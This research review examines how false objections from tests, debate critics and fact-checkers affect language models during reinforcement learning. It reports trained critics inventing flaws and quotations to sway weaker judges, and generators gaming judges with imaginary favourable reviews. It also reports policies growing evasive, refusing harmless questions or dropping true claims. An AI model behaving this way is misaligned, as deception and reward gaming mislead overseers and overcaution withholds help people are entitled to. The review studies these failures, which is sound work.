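Programmers often complain that coding models add needless exception handling, code that intercepts errors while a program runs. *beware llms pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a function that reads a number from a database. If the query fails, the function logs a warning and returns 0, so the rest of the program treats the failure as a real zero. The post attributes this behaviour to reinforcement learning that penalises crashes and failed unit tests. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) made a similar complaint on social media, jokingly petitioning for "improved rewards in cases of exceptions".

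Neither post measures the habit or tests its cause. Their explanation also concerns a different error from the one that false-positive critiques produce. A test that fails a function for crashing is correct. If the function returns 0 instead, it hides the fault and may pass a test it should fail, so faulty code is accepted.

*ParanoiaEval* (2026) measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. When the instructions didn't specify how much protection a task needed, agents added too much, and their violation rates rose by up to 68.7 percentage points. Because the benchmark tests finished agents, it can't identify what in their training caused this behaviour.

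Models also differ in how often they add error handling. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), researchers had three models write Python scripts for 150 construction-safety prompts. Error handling appeared in 3.3% of scripts from GPT-4o-Mini, 21.3% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.3% from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers regarded the low rates as a weakness. These models are old, and the percentages don't show whether a given script needed error handling. A comparison with human code would help only if it used the same tasks. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) reports explicit exception handling in about 3% of its reference code, but that code came from different tasks, so the gap between 3% and 23% doesn't measure how much error handling is excessive.

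There appears to be no direct evidence for or against the common claim that false objections from tests or reviewers make models write defensive code. To test it, researchers would need to count unneeded checks and exception handlers in one model's code before and after reinforcement learning. No published study appears to have done so, or to have varied how often tests or reviewers raise false objections.

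In a SWE-Gym task from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the issue described a fault with a certain kind of array, but the hidden test also tried a plain integer, so a patch that handled only arrays failed. The two auditing models disagreed about whether the test was unfair, since the issue also named an underlying cause that affects integers. If many tests go beyond their issues like this, a policy could earn more reward by handling inputs the issue doesn't mention, and might then do the same in tasks where the extra code serves no purpose. The effect of critics is harder to predict, because CriticGPT's critiques sometimes recommended defensive code and sometimes criticized it.

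An easy first test would be to count exception handlers and type checks in patches from the policies that Zhang and colleagues trained on the original and audited tasks. If the policies trained on the original tasks add more of them on the same benchmark problems, that would be a reason to run the more demanding experiment, which keeps the tasks identical and changes only the false objections.

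## Critics trained to win: two debate experiments

The tests and answer checkers in those studies followed fixed rules during training, but a critic can train alongside the policy. The critics in the earlier debate study weren't trained this way, but two experiments from 2026 rewarded critics for winning.

In both experiments, the same language model wrote solutions to mathematics problems as the generator and argued against solutions as the critic. A weaker model judged the result and was not changed by training.

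*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind experiment, bases rewards on a judge that votes eight times on each solution. If r is the share of votes for the generator, the generator's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. When a solution is correct and the critic reports no flaw, the generator should win all eight votes, so the critic's reward is 0. If the critic invents a flaw and one vote changes, its reward is 0.125. There is no penalty for a false claim, so under the cost formula for OpenAI's code reviewer, the critic's threshold for reporting a flaw would be zero.

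The DeepMind team accepts that the critic may lie, because developers would deploy only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the exchange. In a post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team says it mostly cares whether the first answer is correct and aligned, and compares the critic to a lawyer who argues one side whatever the truth. But the critic's lies in training can still change that first answer if they work better against some correct solutions than against others.

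### A judge that rejected more and more correct answers

The DeepMind researchers contrast their results with a smaller experiment by another group, which used the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, played both the generator and the critic. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In the short format, the critic replied once to the solution. In the long format, the generator then wrote a rebuttal and the critic replied again. The group also trained one generator against the judge with no critic, which they expected to perform worst, and another against the answer key, which they expected to perform best.

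After about 50 steps of training in the long format, the judge's verdicts matched the answer key much less often, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The group read the debates and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, often for falling short of a complete proof. It had also learned to call a solution correct in its first reply and then call it wrong in its closing statement, when the generator could no longer answer.

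The generator's accuracy on held-out problems rose anyway. With the Llama judge, both debate formats ended between the floor and the ceiling. In repeat runs with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, wrongful rejections still increased, though more slowly, and all four kinds of training gave similar accuracy. This judge had classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

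The evidence is limited. The plots come from one random seed, and the group had spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the prompts for the version without a critic. The group also did no run with an untrained critic, which would have shown whether training the critic mattered.

The DeepMind researchers add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems. They think this is why the group capped the model's reasoning at 768 tokens, which made the task artificially harder. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish within the cap, which even a very poor judge might reward.

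### Why the ranking survived

A policy can improve while its judge gets worse because training only compares answers to the same question. In the MATH experiment, it compared eight debates on one problem. If the critic's harshness lowers every solution's vote count by the same amount, subtracting the group's average removes the effect.

In practice, harshness usually shrinks the difference between correct and wrong solutions as well. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that half of the solutions are correct and that the judge accepts or rejects each one once.

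| | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Verdicts that match the answer key | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild critic | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.5% |
| Harsh critic | 20% | 5% | 57.5% | 33% |
| Critic that always wins | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

With the mild critic, a correct solution scores 0.30 above its group's average and a wrong one scores 0.30 below it. With the harsh critic, the judge rejects four out of five correct solutions and both gaps shrink to 0.075. Training still makes correct solutions more likely, but at a quarter of the previous strength, because Youden's index J falls from 0.60 to 0.15. A third of the groups provide no training signal because the judge rejects all eight solutions. Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation that studies debate, makes the general point that a generator can improve without the judge becoming more accurate,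 as long as the judge's signal is informative on average.

This works only if the critic is equally harsh on all correct solutions. Suppose instead that, after hearing the harsh critic, the judge accepts 10% of plain correct solutions, 5% of wrong ones, and 25% of correct ones that answer likely objections in advance. Correct solutions still rank above wrong ones, but a generator gains only five percentage points by being correct and another fifteen by answering objections in advance, so its strongest incentive is to add those answers. As with the rule against `\[` in the arithmetic experiments, accuracy would keep rising while the style changed. Neither debate experiment reports how often the judge accepted correct solutions of different styles.

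Another DeepMind run fits the idea that the ranking can survive dishonest critics. The researchers weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. They told the generator to give wrong answers and the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it. The generator still stopped following its instruction and began to solve the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as in debates with ordinary prompts.

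### The larger experiment

The DeepMind researchers used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and let the model reason privately. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

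| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but the gain was only two points. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of this gain because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent.

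They consider what happened after the peak more important. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the generator had learned to produce wrong answers that the judge voted for. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters to a developer who has no answer key and can't tell when to stop training.

Part of the stability may come from slower training. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the generator's role. They don't describe a run with only the judge at that lower rate, so it is uncertain how much the critic contributed.

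The debate results also don't show how often the judge wrongly rejected correct solutions. The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP counts correct solutions that the judge accepted, TN wrong solutions that it rejected, FP wrong solutions that it accepted, and FN correct solutions that it rejected. The score is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It stayed high for much longer with a critic than without one.

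But the score can stay steady while the kind of error changes. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones scores 0.73. A judge that accepts no wrong ones but rejects 14 correct ones scores 0.72. A critic could move a judge from the first pattern to the second and barely change the score. Separate rates for the two errors would show whether this happened.

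### What the critic learned to say

Most of the DeepMind runs gave the critic an "Honest Broker" prompt, which told it to confirm correct solutions and ignore minor issues, and described getting the generator unfairly marked down as a failure of its role. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. Another prompt told the critic to present the strongest evidence against every solution, and the critic ended up behaving the same way. The instruction to be honest had no lasting effect because conceding earned no reward.

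The critic settled on two kinds of objection. In the first, it pointed out steps the generator had skipped or claims it had not justified, and these objections convinced the judge. In the second, it nitpicked the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. These nitpicks sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

These two kinds of objection should affect the generator differently. A complaint about a problem's wording applies equally to every solution. The researchers' algorithm is proprietary, but it samples several solutions to the same problem, which suggests that it compares them. If so, a nitpick that takes one vote from each of them would have little effect on the generator, unless a solution can prevent the complaint by adding a sentence such as "we take x to be real". An objection to a skipped step depends on the solution, so it rewards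 solutions that show more steps, whether or not the reader needs them.

Against the weakened judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem, and using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. The critic's valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. Invented quotations should be among the easiest false claims to detect, since the judge can compare them with the solution, but a judge that hardly reasons before it votes may not check. The standard judge, which worked through the solution and the critique step by step, was harder to fool.

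Critique length mattered even with the standard judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer arguments, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and added a penalty that grew with each extra word. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but accuracy remained stable.

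This collapse seems to conflict with the MATH experiment, where accuracy rose even though the judge rejected many correct solutions. The difference may be how much signal was left in the votes. Eight votes per solution can preserve a faint signal. If each vote independently goes to a correct solution 5% of the time and to a wrong one 1% of the time, 34% of correct solutions and 8% of wrong ones get at least one vote. But a critic that wins every vote against every solution leaves the generator nothing to learn from. A critic that loses only to solutions written in a certain way would be worse, because the generator would learn to write that way. The DeepMind researchers didn't publish the collapsed runs in enough detail to show which of these happened.

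A word limit that reduces wrongful rejections could also increase wrongful acceptances, because a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error in a long proof. The researchers still expect that without some restriction on the players, debate training will usually produce a critic that manipulates the judge.

### What the generator learned

If a critic attacks every solution, the generator might respond by padding its solutions, answering objections in advance, or writing better proofs. The published evidence consists of the researchers' notes and a few transcripts from the training runs.

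The clearest case of text written to preempt objections came from training without a critic. The generator learned to insert remarks in the voices of the judge and of Bob, the critic's name in its prompt. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

In one transcript, the problem asks in how many orders a secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch, given that letter 8 is already typed. The generator counted 128 orders, since each of the first seven letters may or may not remain. It then wrote an imaginary review in which Bob could find no flaws and the judge found the logic easy to follow. The real judge agreed, but the correct count is 704, because letter 9 may also have been typed already or may arrive at any point during the afternoon's typing.

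Those remarks are defensive verbosity by the definition used here, and training with only a judge was enough to produce them. Late in the debate runs, the researchers no longer saw this behaviour, although the generator still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic therefore removed one kind of padding, presumably because a real critique makes a fictional one less persuasive.

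The transcripts from the debate runs contain a different kind of extra material. One problem was to find the values of x that make log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. About 60% of the way through training, the generator solved it correctly by setting the middle term squared equal to the product of the other two. It also checked the domain, substituted both answers into the sequence, and separately considered the case where the first term is zero. That last check was redundant because every geometric sequence satisfies the equation, whatever its first term.

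The critic attacked the redundant check. It falsely claimed that the separate treatment of zero contradicted the rest of the derivation and that the solution had not proved its two answers were the only ones. In the vote the paper prints, the judge reworked the algebra and rejected both claims.

Another transcript, from a run with the weakened judge, shows the same pattern. The problem gives y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ and asks about the sum x + y. The generator solved it by substitution. It also studied the derivative of ln t / t, checked its result in the original equation and added a second derivation. The critic told the judge to look carefully at the derivative, although the answer didn't depend on it. This critique cast doubt on one part of the solution without making a specific false claim.

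In both cases, extra material gave the critic something to attack. This fits the part of the worked example about critics that flag claims, where each additional claim is another chance for a false objection. It suggests that padding may not protect a generator from a critic that must find fault with everything. But these are only two transcripts, and the researchers picked them to illustrate other points.

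In a third transcript, the generator had to find the smallest value of a product of two sums that add up to 8. It derived a lower bound for one of the sums and assumed that the sum could reach it. The critic pointed out that at the bound, the cubic equation whose roots should be the three ratios has only one real root, so no positive numbers give that value. The objection was correct and decisive, and the judge accepted it. A generator that often loses votes this way should learn to check that its bounds can be reached, which would make its answers more reliable. However, this transcript comes from about 65% of the way through training, and the generator still left out the check.

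Some of the generator's thoroughness may come from its prompt rather than from training, which complicates any conclusion about style. The prompt tells the generator from the start that an opponent will search its solution for any error or omission, and that a less capable judge will rely on its explanation. The generator also had no word limit on its solutions, so nothing directly discouraged extra checks.

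The two-point gain in accuracy is the only measured sign of better mathematics, and it is based on final answers rather than proofs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* does not report the length of solutions, the number of redundant checks or the share of hedged statements. Researchers with access to the saved models could measure all three on problems that both the judge-only and the debate policies solve correctly. If the debate policy writes longer solutions to those problems, they could delete the redundant parts and have the judge vote again with the same critique. A drop in votes would mean the padding had increased the reward.

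### Rebuttals and penalties

A generator that can answer the critic directly has less reason to put defensive text in its solution. In some of the DeepMind runs, the generator wrote a short rebuttal after the critique and received the same reward for it as for the solution. Developers would discard the rebuttal at deployment, so this could keep defensive text out of the answer users see, but no one has measured whether it does.

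The rebuttal helped when the judge was weakened. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable longest when the generator could reply to the critique, less long with a critique alone, and least long with neither. The generator's accuracy was also highest with a rebuttal and lowest with neither. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained the generator to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did without one. In the problem about x + y, the generator replied that its derivative was standard and correct, and the judge dismissed the critic's complaint in a few sentences.

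With the standard judge, the rebuttal made no difference, because that judge was already doing well enough without it. The rebuttals also became less pleasant to read over time, as the generator copied the critic's bold type and capitals and began to accuse the critic of misrepresentation. The researchers say this wasn't the behaviour they had hoped for.

Who speaks last also matters. In the MATH experiment's long format, the generator also had a rebuttal, but the critic spoke after it and learned to save its attack for that final turn. Ending with the generator removes that option but lets the generator make a final misleading claim. The paper on the MATH experiment suggests that both sides could instead write their closing statements at the same time, without seeing each other's.

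The same group proposed a large penalty for the critic whenever the generator can show that a critique is spurious. Nobody has reported a test of this, but simple arithmetic shows what it would need. Suppose that a real flaw wins the critic 0.8 of the votes and a false one wins 0.125. The penalty is 1. Whoever rules on critiques correctly calls half of the false ones spurious, and also penalises 10% of the true ones by mistake. If the critic thinks that its objection is real with probability p, its expected gain from raising it is

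p(0.8 − 0.1) + (1 − p)(0.125 − 0.5)

This is positive when p is above about 35%, so the critic would withhold its more doubtful objections. But if the ruling catches only 10% of false critiques, a false objection still earns 0.025 on average, and the critic would again object to everything. With these numbers, the penalty works only if the ruling catches more than one in eight false critiques. The generator can't make that ruling because it would gain by calling every critique spurious, and a judge that believes invented quotations can't reliably make it either.

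Another DeepMind test suggests that it may be hard to reward a critic for honesty. The researchers froze the generator and trained only the critic, using the answer key. When the critic earned reward for classifying each solution correctly, it learned to do this fairly well. It learned slowly when it instead earned reward for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, which meant defending correct solutions as well as attacking wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the judge is too noisy or too resistant to changing its initial verdict. A critic can therefore recognize a correct solution but be unable to earn reward for defending it. This version also needs an answer key, and a developer who has one could use it to reward the generator directly.

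### Whether the critic needs training at all

In the DeepMind researchers' preliminary runs, frozen critics, which can't learn to make spurious objections during training, did about as well as having no critic, or worse. The same was true of runs that allowed a draw. The researchers concluded that the critic and the generator need to train together.

Arcadia Alignment reached nearly the opposite result without training any model. For each of 28 tasks in programming, formal proof and grid puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every exchange, and the score was its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. The researchers imitated a trained generator by selecting the solutions with the highest scores, and a trained critic by selecting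 the critiques that lowered the scores most.

On the programming tasks, selecting the solutions that the judge alone scored highest lowered accuracy, because those solutions were often convincing but wrong. Adding one ordinary critique reversed this effect. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of task. A rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

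One of the study's examples shows how a damaging critique can be partly false. A program used a made-up formula for the expected length of a random walk that visits every point of a tree. One critic tested the formula on the smallest tree with two branches, calculated that the right answer was 6, and noted that the formula also gave 6. The judge put the chance that the program was correct at 0.59. Another critic used the same tree, calculated 4, and said the formula was wrong. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

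The right answer is 5. The walk takes one step to the first branch, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other branch. The program was wrong, so the second critic won the right verdict even though it claimed the answer was 4. A judge that had checked the sum, as the best judges in the earlier debate study did, would have caught both mistakes. If the program had printed 5, the same claim would probably have led the judge to reject it too. The judge in this study had to answer in a single word without reasoning first, although letting it reason on the programming tasks changed the results little.

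False objections also made true ones less convincing. The critics had no private space for reasoning, so they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the researchers write, the judge distrusted everything the critic said. A critic that raises many false alarms can therefore lead a judge to accept wrong answers as well as reject correct ones.

The two experiments may conflict on untrained critics because their methods differ. Selecting among 50 solutions to one task can't reveal habits that work on every task, such as the imaginary reviews in the DeepMind runs. A generator that trains on thousands of problems against the same frozen critic has time to learn which objections the critic never raises. The Arcadia study is also small, and its researchers say their data can't rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic. The DeepMind researchers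 published no figures for their frozen critics.

A follow-up comment under the Arcadia study reports that, in most settings, scoring each solution by its average result over several ordinary critiques accounted for most of the benefit of having more critiques. Picking the most damaging one added little. Averaging also limits the effect of false objections, because one invented flaw counts for only a fraction of the score, whereas picking the most damaging critique selects for any invented flaw that the judge believes. But averaging can't remove a misreading that the model repeats in every critique.

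## Hedging and evasion: answers flagged as harmful or unsupported

In the debate experiments, the judge ruled on solutions that were either right or wrong. Many answers instead give advice or make factual claims, and critics object to their content. A policy can avoid some of these objections by saying less, which is the reason for the prediction in the worked example that such critics would make answers shorter and more hedged. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem with harm labels in 2022, and researchers who train policies with automatic fact-checkers have run into it since.

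### Evasive answers that raters preferred

Anthropic's early assistant learned from separate human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on these prompts. Refusing was also easier to learn than being helpful, because the policy only had to recognise a harmful request. The researchers would have preferred an assistant that explained why a request was harmful, and perhaps talked the user out of it, but the way they collected data made that very hard to learn.

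In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to the labels, since crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. The instructions had asked workers only to choose the more harmless answer. When the researchers later told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, the policy's harmlessness score fell late in training. They suspect the policy was growing more evasive because its reward model still reflected the old labels.

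Most of the old labels were probably not wrongful rejections, which mark down a harmless, informative answer because it sounds dangerous. If one answer explains how to break into a neighbour's wifi and the other declines, the refusal is the better answer. The policy may have extended its refusals from such requests to controversial questions that deserved an answer. Bai and colleagues do not count correct and wrongful rejections separately, so their account shows that a policy becomes evasive when its labels reward evasion, but not that false objections caused the evasiveness.

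### A false critique in Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI replaced those human labels with a model's feedback. In its first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers to provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of this for each prompt and fine-tuned a model on the rewrites from every round. They found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, so some were false positives.

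One published example starts with a question about how to steal from a grocery store. By the second rewrite, the answer called stealing unethical and illegal, strongly advised against it, and suggested assistance programmes and food banks. The third critique said the answer should also have mentioned that theft is illegal, which it already had. The next rewrite added that theft would harm the user and others, and ended with a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique objected that this was too intense for young children, although nothing suggested that a child was asking. The final rewrite dropped both the plea and the mention of the law.

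In this example, a false critique made the answer preachier and a doubtful one made it less informative. Across many prompts, the rewrites were rarely evasive, but successive ones scored higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness. That trade-off is partly intended, because refusing to help with a theft is less helpful to the person asking. The critiques may also have had little effect, since large models did about as well when the researchers asked for a rewrite without a critique.

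In the second stage, where a feedback model replaced the raters, policies trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of their answers to provocative prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy correctly said no and explained why, but then added defensive verbosity by telling the user that they were valued and worthy.

Bai and colleagues reduced these habits by rewording the principles, averaging labels over 16 principles and limiting how confident a label could be. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, its preferences were close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Restricting the labels to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% label implies a reward gap of 4.6, compared with 0.41 for a 60% label. The limit weakens correct labels as well as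 wrong ones, but it would reduce the damage when a critique makes a judge nearly certain of a flaw that doesn't exist.

Bai and colleagues say that the final policy was virtually never evasive. They base this on sample answers and on comparisons by crowdworkers whose prompts were mostly meant to provoke harmful responses. Measuring how often the policy refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous would better test whether wrongful flags had made it too cautious.

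### When "I don't know" pays better than an answer

Experiments that train for factual accuracy give more precise figures on how often policies decline harmless questions. A checker compares each answer with a reference, and developers must decide how much reward to give "I don't know." That choice determines how much damage the checker can do by wrongly rejecting an answer.

Suppose that the policy's answer to a question is correct with probability q, and that the checker rejects a share ρ of correct answers and makes no other mistakes. Answering then earns more on average than abstaining when

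q(1 − ρ) > (R_abstain − R_wrong) / (R_right − R_wrong)

where each R is the reward for that outcome. Recent studies have chosen very different values. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give abstaining the same reward as a right answer. KnowRL, one of the five methods retested in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rewards abstention with half as much as a right answer and penalises wrong answers. The table shows how sure the policy must be before answering pays. For KnowRL it uses only the part of the reward that depends on correctness.

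| Reward design | Right / abstain / wrong | Accurate checker | Checker rejects 20% of correct answers | Checker rejects 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* | 1 / 0.1 / 0 | 10% | 12.5% | 17% |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 / 0 / −1 | 50% | 62.5% | 83% |
| KnowRL | 2 / 1 / −1 | 67% | 83% | never pays |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 / 1 / 0 | never pays more | never pays | never pays |

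Under the reward design used by Wei and colleagues, even a policy that is always right gains nothing by answering instead of abstaining once the checker rejects half of its correct answers.

*TruthRL* trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions from CRAG, a benchmark that supplies retrieved documents, and used a language model to check the answers. The trained policy was right on 56.6% of questions, wrong on 19.4%, and abstained on 24.0%. When a simple rule-based checker replaced the language model, the policy was wrong on 3.6% of questions and its truthfulness score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was −3.6. It therefore gave essentially no right answers and abstained on about 96% of questions.

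Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a faulty checker driving a policy into evasion. The untrained model had answered 48.8% of the questions correctly, so it had many correct answers to give. A rule that rejected most correct answers because of their wording would produce this collapse, but this is an inference from the reward formula. Wei and colleagues explain the result more generally, saying that a language model recognises partial correctness and subtle errors better than a rule does.

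Even with the better checker, raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 increased abstentions from 24.0% to 33.7%. Wrong answers fell by 3.6 percentage points, but right answers fell by 6.1.

Supervised training can produce more extreme refusals. In a baseline called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues took the training questions that the model never answered correctly in 256 attempts, relabelled them "I don't know", and fine-tuned the model on the result. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the model then abstained on 91.3% of problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before fine-tuning. The labels were accurate for the model they came from, so the refusals on mathematics came from overgeneralisation, much like the refusals of controversial questions in 2022.

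### How many right answers the policy withholds

The policy trained by Chen and colleagues kept answering, partly because of the penalty on drift, even though its reward appears to encourage abstaining on everything. In the worked example's solution, training multiplies the odds of one output over another by exp(reward gap / β). Right answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so the odds between them don't change, while wrong answers become rare.

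False flags shift the policy from right answers toward abstention. If the checker rejects a share ρ of right answers, the odds of a right answer over an abstention are multiplied by exp(−ρ/β). For example, if β is 0.1 and the policy starts out 12 times as likely to give the right answer as to abstain, the odds fall to 4.4 to 1 at ρ = 10%. At ρ = 30%, the policy abstains more often than it answers correctly.

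Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The shares of right answers below are calculated from their published error and abstention rates.

| Outcome | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
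| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |

About one in twenty of the extra abstentions on PopQA replaced a right answer, as did about one in six on GPQA. Random guessing among GPQA's four options would be right a quarter of the time, so the trained policy abstained mainly where its answers were no better than guesses. When the prompt required a best guess, the policy was as accurate as the original model, so it had not forgotten the answers it withheld. Withholding right answers is hedging, but the policy withheld few of them compared with the number of errors it avoided.

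Scores that exclude abstentions can hide this drawback. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that the released KnowRL model abstained on most questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its score rose from 2.00 to 5.71, but the metric excludes refusals. For example, a model that gets 20 of 1,000 questions right scores 2%. If it declines 800 and gets 11 of the other 200 right, it scores 5.5% despite giving fewer right answers. KnowRL runs collapsed into refusals when they used the released learning rate or skipped the preliminary supervised stage.

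### True claims lost along with false ones

Longer answers are harder to assess, because a policy can drop individual claims without refusing. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* used a language model to split each answer into claims and check them against documents. An answer earned its main reward only if the documents supported every claim. For open-ended questions, the policy could not see those documents, so an answer could lose its entire main reward because of one true claim that happened to be missing from them.

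The study reports the number of claims and the share that were true. Multiplying them gives the number of true claims in an average answer. The table compares each model before training with the version the researchers preferred, which summarised its reasoning for the checker.

| Model and benchmark | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
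| Qwen3-4B, open-ended questions (LongFact) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about a supplied document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, open-ended questions (LongFact) | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| MiMo-7B, questions about a supplied document | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |

On the biographies, where the models had been mostly wrong, nearly all of the claims the policies dropped were false. On the other two benchmarks, where at least 84% of the claims had been true, the policies dropped several true claims for each false one. The policies also refused some biography questions, about 30% for Qwen and 20% for MiMo according to human reviewers.

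The loss on LongFact also occurred on questions about a supplied document, where the policy could see the text that the checker used. An all-or-nothing reward can therefore make a policy drop true claims even when no evidence is missing, because each extra claim is another chance to fail. Missing evidence could still explain the loss on LongFact, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the web during the test and confirm claims that the training documents did not cover.

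False flags add to that pressure, as in the worked example. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, an answer with 22 of them passes 64% of the time and one with 11 passes 80% of the time, so halving the number of claims raises the expected reward by 0.16. The study's penalty for thin answers subtracts only 0.1 when an answer falls from the richest category to the middle one, so even a policy that never made a mistake could gain by making half as many claims. The study did not measure how many true claims its checker rejected, so the share of the loss due to false flags is unknown.

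A reward for precision can have a similar effect without the all-or-nothing rule. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses

F / (T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

where T is the number of claims and F the number that the checker finds supported. Take an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20. If λ is zero, adding a claim raises the reward only when the checker is more than 71% likely to support it. A true claim that the checker can confirm 70% of the time is better left out. With λ at 0.1, the threshold falls to 63%. The second term was therefore meant to protect detail, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that the released configuration sets its weight to zero.

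Rewards can also push the other way. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy earned reward for covering facts on a checklist. During training, its coverage score rose from about 0.4 to 0.75, its truthfulness score rose from 0.85 to 0.95, and its answers grew longer. The checklist acts like a critic that flags omissions, so the longer answers fit the worked example's prediction for such critics. However, the policy was trained on these scores as rewards, so they may overstate its performance.

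### Penalising contradictions instead of missing evidence

Chen and colleagues count only contradictions against an answer. Their checker, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives a reward of 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. A true claim that the documents don't mention therefore isn't penalized, but an invented one can pass too. To make invented claims less likely to pass, the researchers collected up to ten web pages for each training question in advance and discarded questions with fewer than three.

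On biographies, training reduced the number of claims Qwen3-8B made per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all of the 16 or so claims it cut had counted as false. Some of those may have been true, because the evaluation counted any claim as incorrect if the ten passages it retrieved didn't support it. It would therefore count a true but obscure fact as an error both before and after training.

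The result also can't be credited to the contradiction rule alone, because the biographies in the other study lost mostly false claims too. Chen and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by training their own policies with different rewards. One reward was VeriScore, a fact-checking method that extracts claims and calculates the share that the evidence supports.

| Reward used to train Qwen3-8B | Incorrect claims in biographies | Score on AlpacaEval |
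|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 76.2% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 42.2 |
| Contradiction check on the whole answer | 45.8% | 53.9 |

The policy trained on VeriScore lost quality on AlpacaEval, which uses a model judge to compare the general quality of answers. The policy had raised its share of supported claims by adding true but irrelevant facts and by replacing informative details with broad, trivially true statements. Reward models had already been found to favour this second kind of change, and training on VeriScore, a fact-checker, encouraged it too.

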